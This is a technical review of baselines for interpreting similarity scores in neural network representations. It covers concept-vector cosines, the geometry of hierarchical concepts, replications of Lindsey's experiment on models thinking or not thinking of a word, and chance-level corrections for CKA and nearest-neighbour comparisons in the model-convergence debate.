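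A stricter baseline would compare the text vector for one concept with the image vector for another. The eight concepts give 56 mismatched pairs at each layer without new data. Their cosines would show how much similarity varies between real vectors and test whether the match is specific to the concept. Happy, clean and peaceful are all pleasant, while sad, dirty and chaotic are not. If the text vector for happy had a cosine of 0.4 with the image vector for clean, the 0.47 for emotion would mostly reflect pleasantness.

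Zeng and colleagues also asked whether happy texts and happy images lie close together. To correct for anisotropy, they scaled the states to length 1 and subtracted the midpoint between the text mean and the image mean. Average cosines in UniAR were then 0.17 within text, 0.16 within images and -0.17 between text and images. The last value is negative because the subtraction leaves the two means pointing in exactly opposite directions, which raises cosines within a modality about as much as it lowers cosines between modalities. The size of these values measures the gap between text and images, but the negative sign is not an additional finding.

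They also report that the average happy image is 53 times closer to the average sad image than to the average happy sentence. Centring doesn't affect that ratio, but the design of the pairs does. The happy and sad images are edits of the same pictures, so their averages are bound to be close.

### Cosine and steering success

The steering results are stronger evidence that text and images share directions. At UniAR's middle layers, vectors from the other modality had on average 84% of the effect of same-modality vectors on images and 74% on text.

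Across models, layers and concepts, the cosine between text and image vectors had a rank correlation of 0.38 with how well steering transferred. But the 63 data points come from only seven concepts, each measured at three depths in three models, so they aren't independent and the reported p-value (below 0.01) is too low. The correlation also varied widely by model and steering direction. In UniAR, it was 0.76 for steering images with text vectors and 0.17 for steering text with image vectors. In the other two models, it was negative for steering images with text vectors.

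A near-zero cosine doesn't rule out transfer either. In Emu3.5, the largest of the three models, most of the cosines were close to zero. Yet text vectors steered images slightly better than image vectors did, partly because the image vectors were weak.

### When a cosine of zero is the finding

Low cosines need a baseline too. Park and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, argue that language models represent hierarchies of concepts with right angles. If p is the vector for a broad concept such as "animal" and c the vector for a narrower one such as "mammal", their theory predicts

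p · (c - p) = 0

Park and colleagues centred and whitened the output vectors of Gemma-2B, which have 2,048 dimensions. They then used the vectors of the words in each category to estimate a vector for that category. The 593 noun categories came from WordNet, a database that arranges English words in a hierarchy, and each contained at least 50 words. For a parent category with vector p and a child category with vector c, the cosine between p and c - p was close to zero throughout the hierarchy.

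Critics on the forum LessWrong replied that right angles should be expected by default. *Intricacies of feature geometry in large language models*, a post that gives their full argument, notes that random directions in 2,048 dimensions are already nearly perpendicular, and that whitening pushes vectors further apart. The post shows the same geometry for categories of random words, and even for random output vectors that didn't come from a trained model.

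One of its examples has six words, a to f, whose whitened vectors are perpendicular and of length 1. Call a, b and c "bleggs", and call a a "lant". With averages as concept vectors, the blegg vector is (a + b + c)/3 and the lant vector is a. The dot product of the blegg vector with the lant vector is 1/3, and so is its squared length, so the prediction holds exactly for a made-up hierarchy. (The post adds the three vectors instead of averaging them, which gives -2, but the argument works with averages.)

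High dimension alone does not explain the result, because unrelated vectors do not produce a cosine of zero on this measure. If p and c are perpendicular and equally long, the cosine between p and c - p is -0.71, since c - p contains -p. In response to the criticism, Park and colleagues added a control that replaces each parent with a random category, and the resulting cosines were far from zero.

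The cosine between the parent vector p and the difference c − p, where c is the child vector, is close to zero because the child's words are a subset of the parent's. Suppose that p and c are averages of their word vectors, that the parent has N words, including all the child's words, and that the word vectors are perpendicular with squared length L. Then p · c and p · p both equal L/N, so p · (c − p) is zero whatever the words mean. Park and colleagues confirmed this with a second control, in which they shuffled the output vectors among the words. This destroys the meaning of the categories but keeps the subsets, and the cosines stayed close to zero.

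Park and colleagues then estimated each category's vector from an independent random 70% of its words, so the child's sample was no longer a subset of the parent's. The cosines became negative, around -0.2, with shuffled vectors but stayed near zero with the original vectors. They conclude that the right angles reflect the meaning of the words.

The -0.2 is about what we would expect from sampling error. If the child has half the parent's words, the same calculation with 70% samples gives -0.24. The original vectors don't show this effect because real animal words share a direction that is large compared with the sampling error. So the control is good evidence that the categories have directions of their own, but weaker evidence that the hierarchy is represented by right angles.

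If concept vectors are simple averages over words and a parent's children divide up all its words, the parent's vector p is the weighted average of its children's vectors c. The products p · (c - p), weighted by the number of words, then add up to exactly zero for *any* hierarchy. An average near zero is therefore uninformative, and the evidence is how little the individual children's products vary around it. Park and colleagues used a more elaborate estimate than the average, though they describe the two as similar.

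High cosines between sibling categories, such as mammals and birds, are easier to interpret. Neither category is a subset of the other, so the shuffled vectors are a fair baseline. The siblings' vectors are similar in the original data but nearly perpendicular after shuffling, so the similarity must come from what the words mean or how people use them.

*Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) supports the second possibility. It derives a hierarchical arrangement from how often words appear near each other. The principal components of this arrangement separate broad categories first, then finer ones. The arrangement appears in word2vec and in language models, and it doesn't require concept vectors to be exactly perpendicular.

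## Testing whether a model is thinking of a word

Researchers also use concept vectors to search a model's states for a concept. For example, they take the cosine between the vector for "bread" and the state at some token, and treat a high value as a sign that the model represents bread there. In one such experiment, a model copies a sentence while thinking about something else. This experiment has given seemingly opposite results depending on the baseline.

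### Lindsey's experiment

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026; first published on Anthropic's website in 2025) tested whether Anthropic's Claude models can control their internal states. Lindsey prompted the model to write a given sentence, such as "The old clock on the wall ticked loudly", and nothing else. The prompt also included an instruction to think, or not to think, about an unrelated word such as "aquariums" while writing.

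Lindsey computed a concept vector for each of 50 words by taking the model's state just before it answers a prompt like "Tell me about aquariums" and subtracting the average of the corresponding states for 100 baseline words. The score is the cosine between this vector and the model's state at each token of the copied sentence.

In all the models, the word's average score was above baseline under "think" and higher than under "don't think". In most of them, it was above baseline even under "don't think". The gap between the two instructions usually appeared in the second half of the network and shrank near the very end. Promising a reward or punishment for thinking about the word had much the same effect as the direct instructions. But the gap was much smaller or absent when the prompt only mentioned the word positively or negatively, as in "I often think about aquariums" and "I don't often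 think about aquariums".

### Which baseline each plot uses

"Above baseline" has two meanings in these results. Some plots show the score at each token for a single word and sentence, with shaded regions based on the concept vectors of 100 additional control words, such as "islands" and "pepper". Readers can therefore compare the score for "aquariums" with the scores for words the prompt never mentioned. Lindsey does not specify whether the shading covers one standard deviation, a 95% interval or the full range.

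Other plots show the score layer by layer, averaged over tokens, sentences and words. Only the first kind of plot uses the control words, so the baseline here is apparently zero. The bands in these plots are probably standard errors of the mean, since Lindsey defines error bars that way in a general note on methods. For an average over 50 words, the standard error is only about a seventh of the standard deviation between words.

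A single unrelated word could easily fall outside such a standard-error band, whereas the shaded regions in the token plots show how high unrelated words can score.

### Why a single word doesn't rest at zero

Zero is a reasonable baseline for the average over many words. Because Lindsey subtracts the average of the 100 baseline words, the concept vectors of those words add up to exactly zero, and so do their dot products with any state. The dot products for other words of a similar kind should also average about zero.

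A single word can be well above or below zero even if nothing in the prompt relates to it. Let μ be the mean of the states at the tokens of copied sentences, e the deviation of one state h from that mean, and c a concept vector. Then

cos(h, c) = (μ · c) / (‖h‖ ‖c‖) + (e · c) / (‖h‖ ‖c‖)

The first term, which we can call the word's resting score, is roughly the same for every prompt. It differs between words because some concept vectors lie closer to the mean vector than others. The longer the mean vector is relative to the deviations, the more the resting scores dominate.

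The second term contains any effect of the instruction. It equals cos(e, c) times ‖e‖/‖h‖, a ratio of about √(1 - b) for a typical state, where b is the baseline cosine of raw states. If an instruction raises cos(e, c) from 0 to 0.3, the score rises by 0.27 in a model with a baseline of 0.2, but by only 0.03 in one with a baseline of 0.988, the value Jeong found in the smallest Gemma 3 model tested.

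Gaps in raw cosine are therefore hard to compare between models. Lindsey found that earlier and less capable Claude models typically had a larger gap between "think" and "don't think". That could mean they respond more strongly to the instruction, or just that their states have a shorter mean vector.

### Fourteen open models

Two replications on open models followed in July 2026. The larger one covers 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Tulu 3 families, ranging from 0.3 to 235 billion parameters. It uses Lindsey's words, sentences and prompts but replaces the zero baseline in the layer plots with a 95% band computed from unrelated concept vectors, such as those for "umbrella" and "kaleidoscope".

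The score rose above this band under "think" in every model, including one with only 270 million parameters. It stayed near the band under "don't think" but was often slightly positive. As in the Claude models, the gap between the two conditions generally emerged in the later layers, and prompts that only mentioned the word produced a much smaller gap.

The researchers describe the band as a 95% confidence interval, which could mean either the range that contains 95% of unrelated words or a confidence interval for their average. The first extends about two standard deviations either side of the average. The second, with 100 unrelated words, would be ten times narrower, so the result is much stronger if the band shows the spread of single words.

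A few outlier dimensions dominated the cosines in the Gemma 3 models and made the results very noisy. To correct for this, the researchers ran 50 prompts in which the model only had to copy a sentence, averaged the states at the copied tokens, and subtracted this average from every state before taking cosines. None of these prompts contains a thinking word, so the subtraction can't remove the signal. It removes the first term of the formula above and stops the mean vector from shrinking the second. The other two model families gave clear results without this subtraction.

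To compare models, the researchers divided each word's gap by its standard deviation across sentences. They found no clear trend with size in the Qwen or Gemma models, but each family has too few models to rule one out. Since even very small models show the effect, they suspect a simple mechanism that Lindsey had also proposed. In this mechanism, the instruction marks the coming sentence as a place where attention should bring in the word.

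The baseline also matters at the last layer. In newer Claude models such as Opus 4.1, the word's score has fallen back to baseline by then, and Lindsey calls such a representation "silent" because it can have almost no effect on the output. In older Claude models, the score is still above baseline, which Lindsey compares to an impulse to say the word. The replication found both patterns in Qwen3-14B, where "mirrors" returns to baseline and "denim" doesn't. But a word whose score is high even when the model isn't thinking of it could stay above a shared baseline without any impulse to say it, so each word needs its own baseline at that layer.

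### A prompt that never mentions the word

The smaller replication provides that reference. It covers one model, the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 27B, and uses Lindsey's 50 words, 50 sentences and 99 baseline words (Lindsey's list of 100 contains "butterflies" twice). Besides "think" and "don't think", the researcher added a "no mention" condition in which the prompt asks only for the sentence.

"Don't think" is an incomplete control because the word is still in the prompt. Lindsey suggests that some attention heads carry information from earlier tokens forward fairly indiscriminately, so the mere presence of "aquariums" could raise its score later on. With three conditions one can separate these influences:

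| Comparison | What differs between the prompts |
|---|---|
| Think minus don't think | Whether the instruction is positive or negative |
| Don't think minus no mention | The presence of the word, in a negative instruction |
| Think minus no mention | The presence of the word, in a positive instruction |

The researcher first tried Lindsey's way of building concept vectors, but on Gemma these vectors distinguished poorly between text about a concept and unrelated text. For the plots, the researcher instead used vectors built from the states at the word itself in four short sentences, such as "Tell me about blood." These generally gave stronger effects in the same direction.

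When the researcher plotted scores against the concept vectors of the 99 baseline words, as in Lindsey's token plots, the effect almost disappeared. At layer 41 of 62, the "think" score was nearly always within one standard deviation of the unrelated words, and the difference between "think" and "don't think" was small compared with that range.

The researcher then subtracted the "no mention" score from the "think" score for the same word and sentence. The average difference rose from about layer 30 and levelled off above layer 40. Under "don't think", the difference from "no mention" was at least ten times smaller.

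### How an effect can be clear and still lie inside the band

These results don't contradict each other. The band shows how much resting scores differ *between words*, and the paired difference removes each word's resting score. A small invented example shows how this works:

| Word | No mention | Think | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blood | -0.030 | -0.019 | 0.011 |
| Milk | 0.005 | 0.013 | 0.008 |
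| Denim | 0.034 | 0.045 | 0.011 |

The average increase of 0.010 is much smaller than the standard deviation of the "no mention" scores, which is 0.032. "Denim" scores higher when nobody mentions it than "blood" does when the model is told to think about blood. But the increase is nearly the same for all three words. The increases have a standard deviation of 0.0017, so the standard error of their average is 0.001, and the average is ten standard errors above zero.

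Given the band, someone who sees a single cosine for "blood" in Gemma 3 27B and doesn't know the word's resting score can't tell whether the model has been told to think about blood. The paired differences support the claim that the instruction raises the word's score on average. More data would make that claim more certain but would not narrow the band.

The replication kept 1,784 pairs of a word and a sentence, but they provide less data than 1,784 independent pairs would. They come from only 50 words and 50 sentences, and all the words share one "no mention" run per sentence. An accurate standard error therefore requires resampling both words and sentences. *Measuring Activation Control in Large Language Models* (Kowalski, Fonseca Rivera et al., 2026) does this for a similar test with ten words and 25 open models.

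Kowalski and colleagues also use a third measure of spread. For each word, they subtract the average score without an instruction from the average score under "think", then divide by the standard deviation of the word's no-instruction scores *across sentences*:

d′ = (average under "think" - average without instruction) / standard deviation across sentences

For Gemma 3 27B, d′ averages 6.08 over the ten words, so the effect is about six standard deviations between sentences, although it was less than one standard deviation between words. A single sentence may be enough to detect the instruction once the word's own resting score is known.

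The comparison is not exact. Kowalski and colleagues built their concept vectors as Lindsey did, but they measured the length of the state's projection onto the vector instead of the cosine. They also report the value from the layer where it is highest, which would make d′ slightly positive even if the instruction had no effect. That bias is far too small to explain a value of 6.

For "think", d′ ranges from 0.74 in GPT-OSS 120B to 16.06 in GLM 4.6V. Gemma 4 31B, at 1.38, is well below the older Gemma 3 27B. A low d′ can mean that the instruction has little effect, or that the word's score varies a lot between sentences anyway.

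### Whether the increase is specific to the word

The paired difference for "bread" could be positive even if the model represented nothing about bread in particular, because an instruction to think about bread might make the model's states more similar to *every* concept vector. To rule this out, one has to measure how much the scores of other words rise under the same instruction.

Kowalski and colleagues did this in a harder task, in which Gemma 3 27B factorised polynomials while thinking about one of 30 concepts. If x_c is the score for the instructed concept c, and x_k the score for another concept k, their corrected effect is

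(x_c with instruction - x_c without) - average over the 29 others of (x_k with instruction - x_k without)

The first bracket removes the resting score of the instructed concept, and the second term removes any general rise in scores. The corrected effect was positive at all five difficulty levels, although at the hardest level its interval included zero. The scores of the uninstructed concepts rose as the problems got harder, so the uncorrected difference would have overstated how well the model kept to the instructed concept.

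### Sentences the model failed to copy

In the Gemma replication, the model often worked the word into the sentence it was copying instead of only thinking about it. It failed to copy the sentence exactly in 712 of 2,500 "think" trials (28%), but in only 4 of 2,500 "don't think" trials. In all four, the sentence contained the forbidden word. In one, the model was told not to think about bread while copying "Fresh bread was baking in the oven", and it wrote "Warm material was progressing within the heated compartment".

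The researcher excluded all 716 word-sentence combinations from every condition. This keeps the comparison fair because each remaining "think" score has a counterpart for the same word and text. If the failed copies had stayed in, some of the increase would have come from the word's presence in the output. A few exclusions were unnecessary because 31 of the failed copies differed from the original only in apostrophe style.

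The remaining trials may not be typical. The researcher suspects that the model was thinking about the word most strongly in the trials that failed. If so, excluding those trials makes the effect look smaller than it is. The exclusions also limit the result to combinations where the model could keep the word out of its writing.

Kowalski and colleagues used a looser rule, accepting any copy whose character similarity to the original was at least 0.85. This kept 93% of Gemma 3 27B's trials across all conditions. However, adding "bread" and a space to a 54-character sentence still gives a similarity of 2 × 54 / (54 + 60), or about 0.95. Some accepted copies may thus contain the thinking word, which would raise the "think" score.

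The larger replication avoided the problem by supplying the correct sentence as the model's answer and recording the states as the model processed it. This keeps every trial, but some of the states come from text the model would not have written.

### Reading the states in other ways

The Gemma researcher also examined the states with two tools that don't use a cosine. The first was a natural language autoencoder, a model trained to turn a single state into a written description. The researcher applied it to every copied token for 8 words and 16 sentences. GPT-4.1 then rated how clearly each description referred to the thinking word, on a scale from 0 to 100.

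| Measure | Think | Don't think | No mention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score per token | 54.4 | 1.2 | 0.04 |
| Average of the highest score in each sentence | 91.4 | 10.3 | 0.2 |

For "blood", one description under "think" mentioned "a crimson stain", while descriptions of the same token in the other conditions referred to a grammar or sentence-completion exercise. In the "no mention" column, which is the baseline, the autoencoder and GPT-4.1 almost never find the word when there is no reason for it to be there, so false alarms can't explain the 54.4.

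The second tool was a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a state into a small number of learned features. Many of these features respond to a recognisable topic. Features related to the thinking word were active under "think" and almost never under "don't think". The researcher gives no averages, because the automatic method of choosing features was unreliable and only a few features had been checked by hand. An earlier method guaranteed a baseline of zero, so any activity would have looked like an effect.

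The researcher concludes that the effect is real and large, and that the cosine was the crudest of the three measures. All three agree, which is good evidence that the effect is real. Whether it is large depends on the scale. The score of 54.4 measures how easily a trained reader can recognise the word in a state, not how much of the state concerns the word, so a small but consistent component could be enough to produce a high score.

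The cosine might also have seemed a less crude measure if the mean had been subtracted from the states first. The researcher attributes the weaker effect in Gemma than in Claude to the presumably much larger states of Claude Opus. Gemma's long mean vector is at least as plausible an explanation, because the larger replication found that the raw cosines of Gemma 3 models were noisy and that subtracting the mean fixed this. The smaller replication left out the first token, whose state was about 20 times as long as the others, but did not subtract the mean from the remaining states.

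### What "don't think" leaves behind

Lindsey found that most Claude models still represent the word above baseline when told not to think about it, much like a person told not to think of a white bear. In Gemma 3 27B, the cosine was almost the same under "don't think" as under "no mention". Kowalski and colleagues likewise found that in most of their 25 models, the word's score returned to about its no-instruction level but did not fall below it.

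The Claude result lacks a "no mention" condition. Resting scores should roughly cancel in an average over 50 words, so the remaining representation is probably real, but running the sentences without mentioning the word would show whether it is.

The result also depends on the measure. In the later layers of Gemma 3 27B, Kowalski and colleagues found that the cosine under the "don't think" instruction was above its no-instruction baseline, while the projection stayed close to its baseline. The projection is the cosine multiplied by the length of the state, and the states had become shorter. For example, if a state's component along the concept vector stays at 5 while its length falls from 100 to 90, the cosine rises from 0.050 to 0.056, although the model represents the word no more strongly than before.

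A low score doesn't show that the model has stopped representing the word either. A commenter on *Measuring Activation Control in LLMs*, the same team's post about their benchmark, pointed out that a model told not to think about bread has to keep track of what to avoid. It might store "avoid bread" along a different direction from "the topic is bread", and a concept vector built from "Tell me about bread" would not detect it. The team agreed this was possible, but replied that keeping such an instruction in mind is part of the ability they want to measure.

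## Baselines for comparing whole models

The cosine between a state from one model and a state from another usually means nothing. The two vectors may have different numbers of coordinates, and even if they don't, the 17th coordinate of one model has no connection with the 17th coordinate of the other. Researchers therefore give both models the same inputs and compare how the states within each model relate to one another, for example which inputs produce similar states.

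Scores that compare whole models also need a baseline. Centring removes the shared mean vector, but unrelated models can still score far above zero when there are few inputs and many dimensions.

### Comparing two sets of states

*ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2025) benchmarks 24 measures for comparing sets of states and notes that no general ground truth exists for what such a measure should capture. Common measures include CKA, representational similarity analysis and mutual nearest neighbours.

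The formula for CKA given earlier is equivalent to the following steps:

1. Collect each model's states for the same n inputs, and centre them.
2. For each model, fill an n × n table with the dot products between all pairs of inputs.
3. Read each table as a list of n² numbers, and take the cosine between the two lists.

Suppose model A has one coordinate and gives "cat", "dog" and "car" the centred states 1, 1 and -2. Model B has two coordinates and gives them (1, 1), (1, -1) and (-2, 0).

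| Pair of inputs | Dot product in A | Dot product in B |
|---|---|---|
| cat, cat | 1 | 2 |
| dog, dog | 1 | 2 |
| car, car | 4 | 4 |
| cat, dog | 1 | 0 |
| cat, car | -2 | -2 |
| dog, car | -2 | -2 |

Each of the last three rows counts twice, because the full table contains both "cat, dog" and "dog, cat". The products of matching entries add up to 36, and the two lists have lengths 6 and 6.32, so CKA is 36/(6 × 6.32), or 0.95.

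Representational similarity analysis (RSA) lists the distances between all pairs of different inputs in each model, then computes the rank correlation between the two lists.

Mutual nearest neighbours uses even less information, because it depends on which inputs are near each other but not on how near they are. For each input, one finds the k nearest other inputs in each model and computes the fraction that the two models share. If k is 10 and the models share three neighbours, the input scores 0.3. The final score is the average over all inputs.

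### How width raises the chance level

We can estimate CKA for unrelated states by shuffling model B's states among the inputs in the example. Swapping B's states for "dog" and "car" lowers CKA from 0.95 to 0.47. The average over all six ways to assign B's three states to the inputs is 0.63.

The average is so high because the dot product of a state with itself is always positive. Every table therefore has positive numbers on its diagonal, and these line up however the inputs are paired with the states. The diagonal raises CKA just as the mean vector raises the cosine.

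The formula for the baseline cosine even carries over. Take n random states with d independent coordinates, each with mean zero and variance 1. The average table has d in each diagonal cell and zero elsewhere, so its squared length is nd². The squared length of a single table averages nd(n + d + 1). The chance level is the ratio of the two:

chance CKA ≈ d / (d + n + 1)

The baseline for two unrelated models is roughly d/n when the number of inputs, n, is much larger than the number of dimensions, d. For models of different widths, *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe, 2024) gives the baseline as the geometric mean of the two models' values.

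The chance level for nearest-neighbour overlap is k/(n - 1) at any width, because each of the k neighbours in one model has that probability of being among the k neighbours in the other. RSA's chance level is close to zero, because RSA leaves out the diagonal and the correlation subtracts each list's average.

Width also inflates CKA when the models share a signal. Gröger and colleagues prove this for states that combine a common signal with independent noise. If r is the CKA with unlimited inputs and b is the chance level, the CKA for n inputs is approximately b + r(1 - b), the same formula as for the cosine in the mean-plus-noise model. The table shows calculated values for 1,024 inputs and two models of equal width.

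| Width d | Chance CKA | CKA when r = 0.25 | Chance nearest-neighbour score (k = 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 192 | 0.16 | 0.37 | 0.01 |
| 768 | 0.43 | 0.57 | 0.01 |
| 4,096 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.01 |
| 8,192 | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.01 |

Two unrelated models with 4,096 dimensions score higher on CKA than two related ones with 768. On the same inputs, CKA would rise with model width even if r stayed the same.

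These values assume equal variance in all directions. Real states vary mostly along a few directions, so d in the formula should be the effective number of directions, which can't be determined from the model's width alone. If a model with 4,096 coordinates has only 100 effective directions, the chance level for 1,024 inputs is 0.09 instead of 0.80.

One remedy is *debiased* CKA, which sets the diagonals to zero and adjusts the centring accordingly. Murphy and colleagues compared a random 1,024 × 1,024 matrix with other random matrices that had 1,024 rows and between 10 and 250,000 columns. Ordinary CKA rose steeply with the number of columns, while debiased CKA stayed at zero. *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* (2025) points out that debiasing corrects only for having few inputs, not for recording only some of the neurons. That is a serious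 limitation in brain research, but researchers can record every coordinate in a language model.

### Two random attention heads

For weights of known size, the chance level can be calculated accurately enough to use. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) examined whether the attention heads of a small language model read the same information from its states, which have 768 dimensions. Each head reads from only 128 directions.

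If W is a head's 128 × 768 weight matrix, the 768 × 768 table M = WᵀW describes which directions the head reads from and how strongly. Bushnaq and colleagues take the cosine between two heads' tables. For random weights with mean zero and variance 1, the calculation goes as follows:

- The average table has 128 in each of its 768 diagonal cells and zero elsewhere, so its squared length is 768 × 128².
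- In a single table, the square of a diagonal entry averages 128² + 2 × 128, and the square of any other entry averages 128. The squared length therefore averages 768 × 128 × (768 + 128 + 1).
- The expected cosine is the ratio of these two numbers, 128/897, or 0.143.

A simulation with 1,000 pairs of random matrices gave the same value, so two heads with a similarity of 0.14 overlap no more than random heads do. If the baseline were zero, 0.14 would look like a small real overlap.

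The states vary much more along some directions than others, so Bushnaq and colleagues also weighted each direction by this variation. No formula gives the baseline for the weighted overlap, so they estimated it by applying the same weighting to random matrices. They then measured the overlap between the directions read by heads in one layer that attend to the previous token. It was close to the random baseline or slightly below it, which the researchers take as weak evidence that the heads pick up different information.

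### Calibrating a score by shuffling

For hidden states, shuffling the data is more reliable than a formula. Gröger and colleagues use this procedure, which works for any similarity score:

1. Compute the score s for the two models with the inputs correctly matched.
2. Shuffle the rows of one model's states, so that its state for one input is paired with the other model's state for a different input, and recompute the score. Repeat this K times, where K is at least 200.
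3. Sort all K + 1 scores, including the real one, and take a high one as the critical value c. For a 5% significance level and K = 200, this is the 191st from the bottom.
4. Set the calibrated score to zero if s is at most c, and to (s - c)/(1 - c) otherwise.

If CKA is 0.85 and the critical value is 0.81, the calibrated score is 0.04/0.19, or 0.21. This is the same share-of-headroom calculation as before, with the critical value instead of the average. A weak but real similarity can therefore score zero if it doesn't exceed the critical value.

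The procedure also gives a p-value, equal to (1 + the number of shuffled scores that reach s) / (K + 1). Gröger and colleagues tried other ways to combine the score with the shuffled scores. Subtracting the shuffled average and using the ordinary share of headroom both worked, but skewed null distributions distorted z-scores.

Shuffling takes little compute for CKA and nearest neighbours because it changes only how the two models' rows are paired, so each model's table and neighbour lists can be reused. On an old consumer graphics card, 200 shuffles took 20 milliseconds for CKA and 52 milliseconds for nearest neighbours.

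The baseline cosine within one layer applies the same idea. To test whether Finnish sentences have states similar to those of their English translations, one can randomly reassign the translations and average the cosines of the resulting pairs. Averaging this result over all possible reassignments gives the average described earlier, which is taken over all Finnish-English pairs.

As with the baseline cosine, the shuffle should break only the relation being tested. Inputs that come in groups have to be shuffled within their groups or as whole groups. *The Platonic Brain* (2026) studies models trained on brain recordings, where neighbouring time windows resemble each other. Free shuffling would destroy that resemblance as well as the match between the two models. The study instead shifts one whole sequence relative to the other and moves whatever passes the end back to the start.

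Shuffling the data can also reveal a problem that testing with random numbers does not. Murphy and colleagues compared image-recognition networks with brain recordings of people looking at the same pictures. Ordinary CKA rose over the networks' layers even when the data were shuffled, so the rise alone doesn't show that later layers resemble the brain more. For brain scans (fMRI), correctly matched data scored only slightly higher than shuffled data, and for magnetic recordings (MEG) there was no difference.

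### Taking the best of many layer pairs

Researchers often don't know which layers of two models correspond, so they compare every layer of one with every layer of the other and report the highest score. The highest of many chance scores is above the average chance score, and deeper models have more layer pairs to compare.

Suppose the scores of unrelated layers are normally distributed, with a mean of 0.30 and a standard deviation of 0.02. Two 12-layer models have 144 layer pairs, and the expected maximum of 144 independent scores is about 2.6 standard deviations above the mean, or 0.35. A 40-layer model and an 80-layer model have 3,200 pairs, which raises the expected maximum to about 3.6 standard deviations above the mean, or 0.37. In practice, neighbouring layers are similar, so there are fewer independent scores and the expected maximum is closer to the mean.

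The effect on nearest-neighbour scores is tiny in absolute terms. With k = 10 and 1,024 inputs, chance scores have a mean of 0.010 and a standard deviation of about 0.001, so the highest of 3,200 such scores would average only 0.013.

Gröger and colleagues correct for this by applying one shuffle to all the layers of a model, recomputing the whole grid of scores and taking its maximum, then repeating the process. The real maximum has to exceed the critical value of these shuffled maxima. Calibrating each layer pair separately and then taking the highest result isn't enough, because this still favors pairs that scored high by chance. In a simulation with unrelated layers, the maximum of the separately calibrated scores still rose with the number of layers.

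Calibrating the maximum can hide real similarity when layer pairs have different chance levels. Suppose one layer pair scores 0.80 with a chance level of 0.80, and another scores 0.50 with a chance level of 0.10. The real maximum and the shuffled maxima are all about 0.80, so the calibrated score is near zero, even though the second pair is far above chance. It is safer to subtract each pair's chance level before taking the maximum, and to do the same for every shuffle.

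### The claim that models are converging

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. A central piece of evidence is that larger vision models and larger language models agree more about which things are similar. To test this, they give a vision model 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia and a language model the captions, compare each layer of one model with each layer of the other, and use the highest score for the two models.

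Larger models are usually both wider and deeper, so chance alone could produce such a trend. Gröger and colleagues repeated the test on 204 pairs, matching each of 12 language models with each of 17 vision models. For each measure, they correlated the language model's capability with the similarity score.

| Measure | Correlation before calibration | Correlation after calibration |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
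| Debiased CKA | 0.65 | -0.01 |
| Procrustes (how well a rotation maps one set of states onto the other) | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours, k = 10 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours, k = 100 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

The trend mostly disappears in the global measures, which depend on the arrangement of all the inputs at once, but the trend in nearest neighbours is unaffected. Gröger and colleagues conclude that models converge on which inputs are near each other but not on the overall geometry, and they call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis. They found the same contrast when comparing video models with language models.

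All 204 pairs were still more similar than chance on both kinds of measure after calibration, but most of the evidence that global similarity grows with capability was gone. The correlation of 0.45 is only weak evidence of a remaining trend, because the 204 pairs involve just 12 language models.

The result also weakens the original paper less than it weakens later work that relied on CKA. According to *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026), Huh and colleagues reported only "a very weak trend" with CKA. Their main measure was mutual nearest neighbours, which passes the test.

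Nearest-neighbour comparisons have a different problem, which calibration can't fix. With 1,024 inputs, an input's ten nearest neighbours are the closest 1%, and many of them may share only a broad topic with it. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) expanded the collection to about a million and found that the trend of similarity rising with capability became much weaker. The chance level was already only 0.01 in the small collection, so it can't explain the change. The larger collection tests whether models match on much finer distinctions, and they seem to converge less on those.

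### Who is near whom, and how near

Gröger and colleagues also tested whether models agree on the distances between close neighbours. They used a version of CKA that replaces each dot product with exp(-D²/2w²), where D is the distance between two states and w is an adjustable width. With a small w, only very close inputs count. At w = 0.1, the raw score was close to 1, but for most model pairs it was no higher than after shuffling.

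This is weak evidence that the distances disagree. If typical distances are around 1, an off-diagonal entry is about exp(-50), which is practically zero. Both tables then have ones on the diagonal and practically zeros elsewhere, so shuffling can't change the score. *Centered Kernel Distance* (2026) describes the same limiting case, in which two independent random clouds have a CKA of exactly 1.

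*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that Gröger and colleagues changed two things at once, since nearest neighbours are local and ignore distances, while CKA is global and depends on them. The paper therefore adds a global measure that ignores distances. For each model, it builds a minimum spanning tree, which is the set of links with the smallest total length that connects all the inputs. The score is the fraction of links that the two models' trees share. For 1,024 inputs, chance agreement is 2/1,024, or about 0.002.

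With the same models, pictures and calibration, this score also generally rose with capability. Across the 204 pairs, it had a rank correlation of 0.968 with the nearest-neighbour score. You et al. agree with Gröger et al. that models converge more on which inputs are related than on exact distances, but reject the restriction to local neighbourhoods.

It is doubtful, however, that the tree measures anything global. The tree always links each input to its nearest neighbour, and because at most two inputs can share such a link, these links make up at least half of the tree. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) found that the tree score mostly repeats the agreement on single nearest neighbours. The models shared more of the other links than chance would predict, but the paper established no trend in that number with model size. The evidence for global convergence is therefore much weaker than the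 correlation of 0.968 suggests.

You et al. then added distances to both measures. Each shared link has weight exp(-|log D_A - log D_B|/t), where D_A and D_B are its scaled lengths in the two models. A smaller t penalizes differences in length more heavily. The last two columns show how much of the original score remained on average.

| t | Weight of a link whose lengths differ by 10% | Nearest neighbours | Spanning tree |
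|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| 0.1 | 0.39 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| 0.01 | 0.0001 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

Under the stricter weight, the trend with capability flattened for both measures. This is more informative than the drop in scores, which such a weight is bound to cause.

The disagreement about distances may still be modest. The percentages are roughly what we would expect if the two lengths of a shared link differed by less than 20% on average. But the lengths could also be this similar by chance, if all close neighbours in a model are about equally far apart. The shuffle can't rule this out because it breaks up the shared links as well as mixing their lengths. One would have to keep the shared links, shuffle only their lengths, and see how far the score falls.

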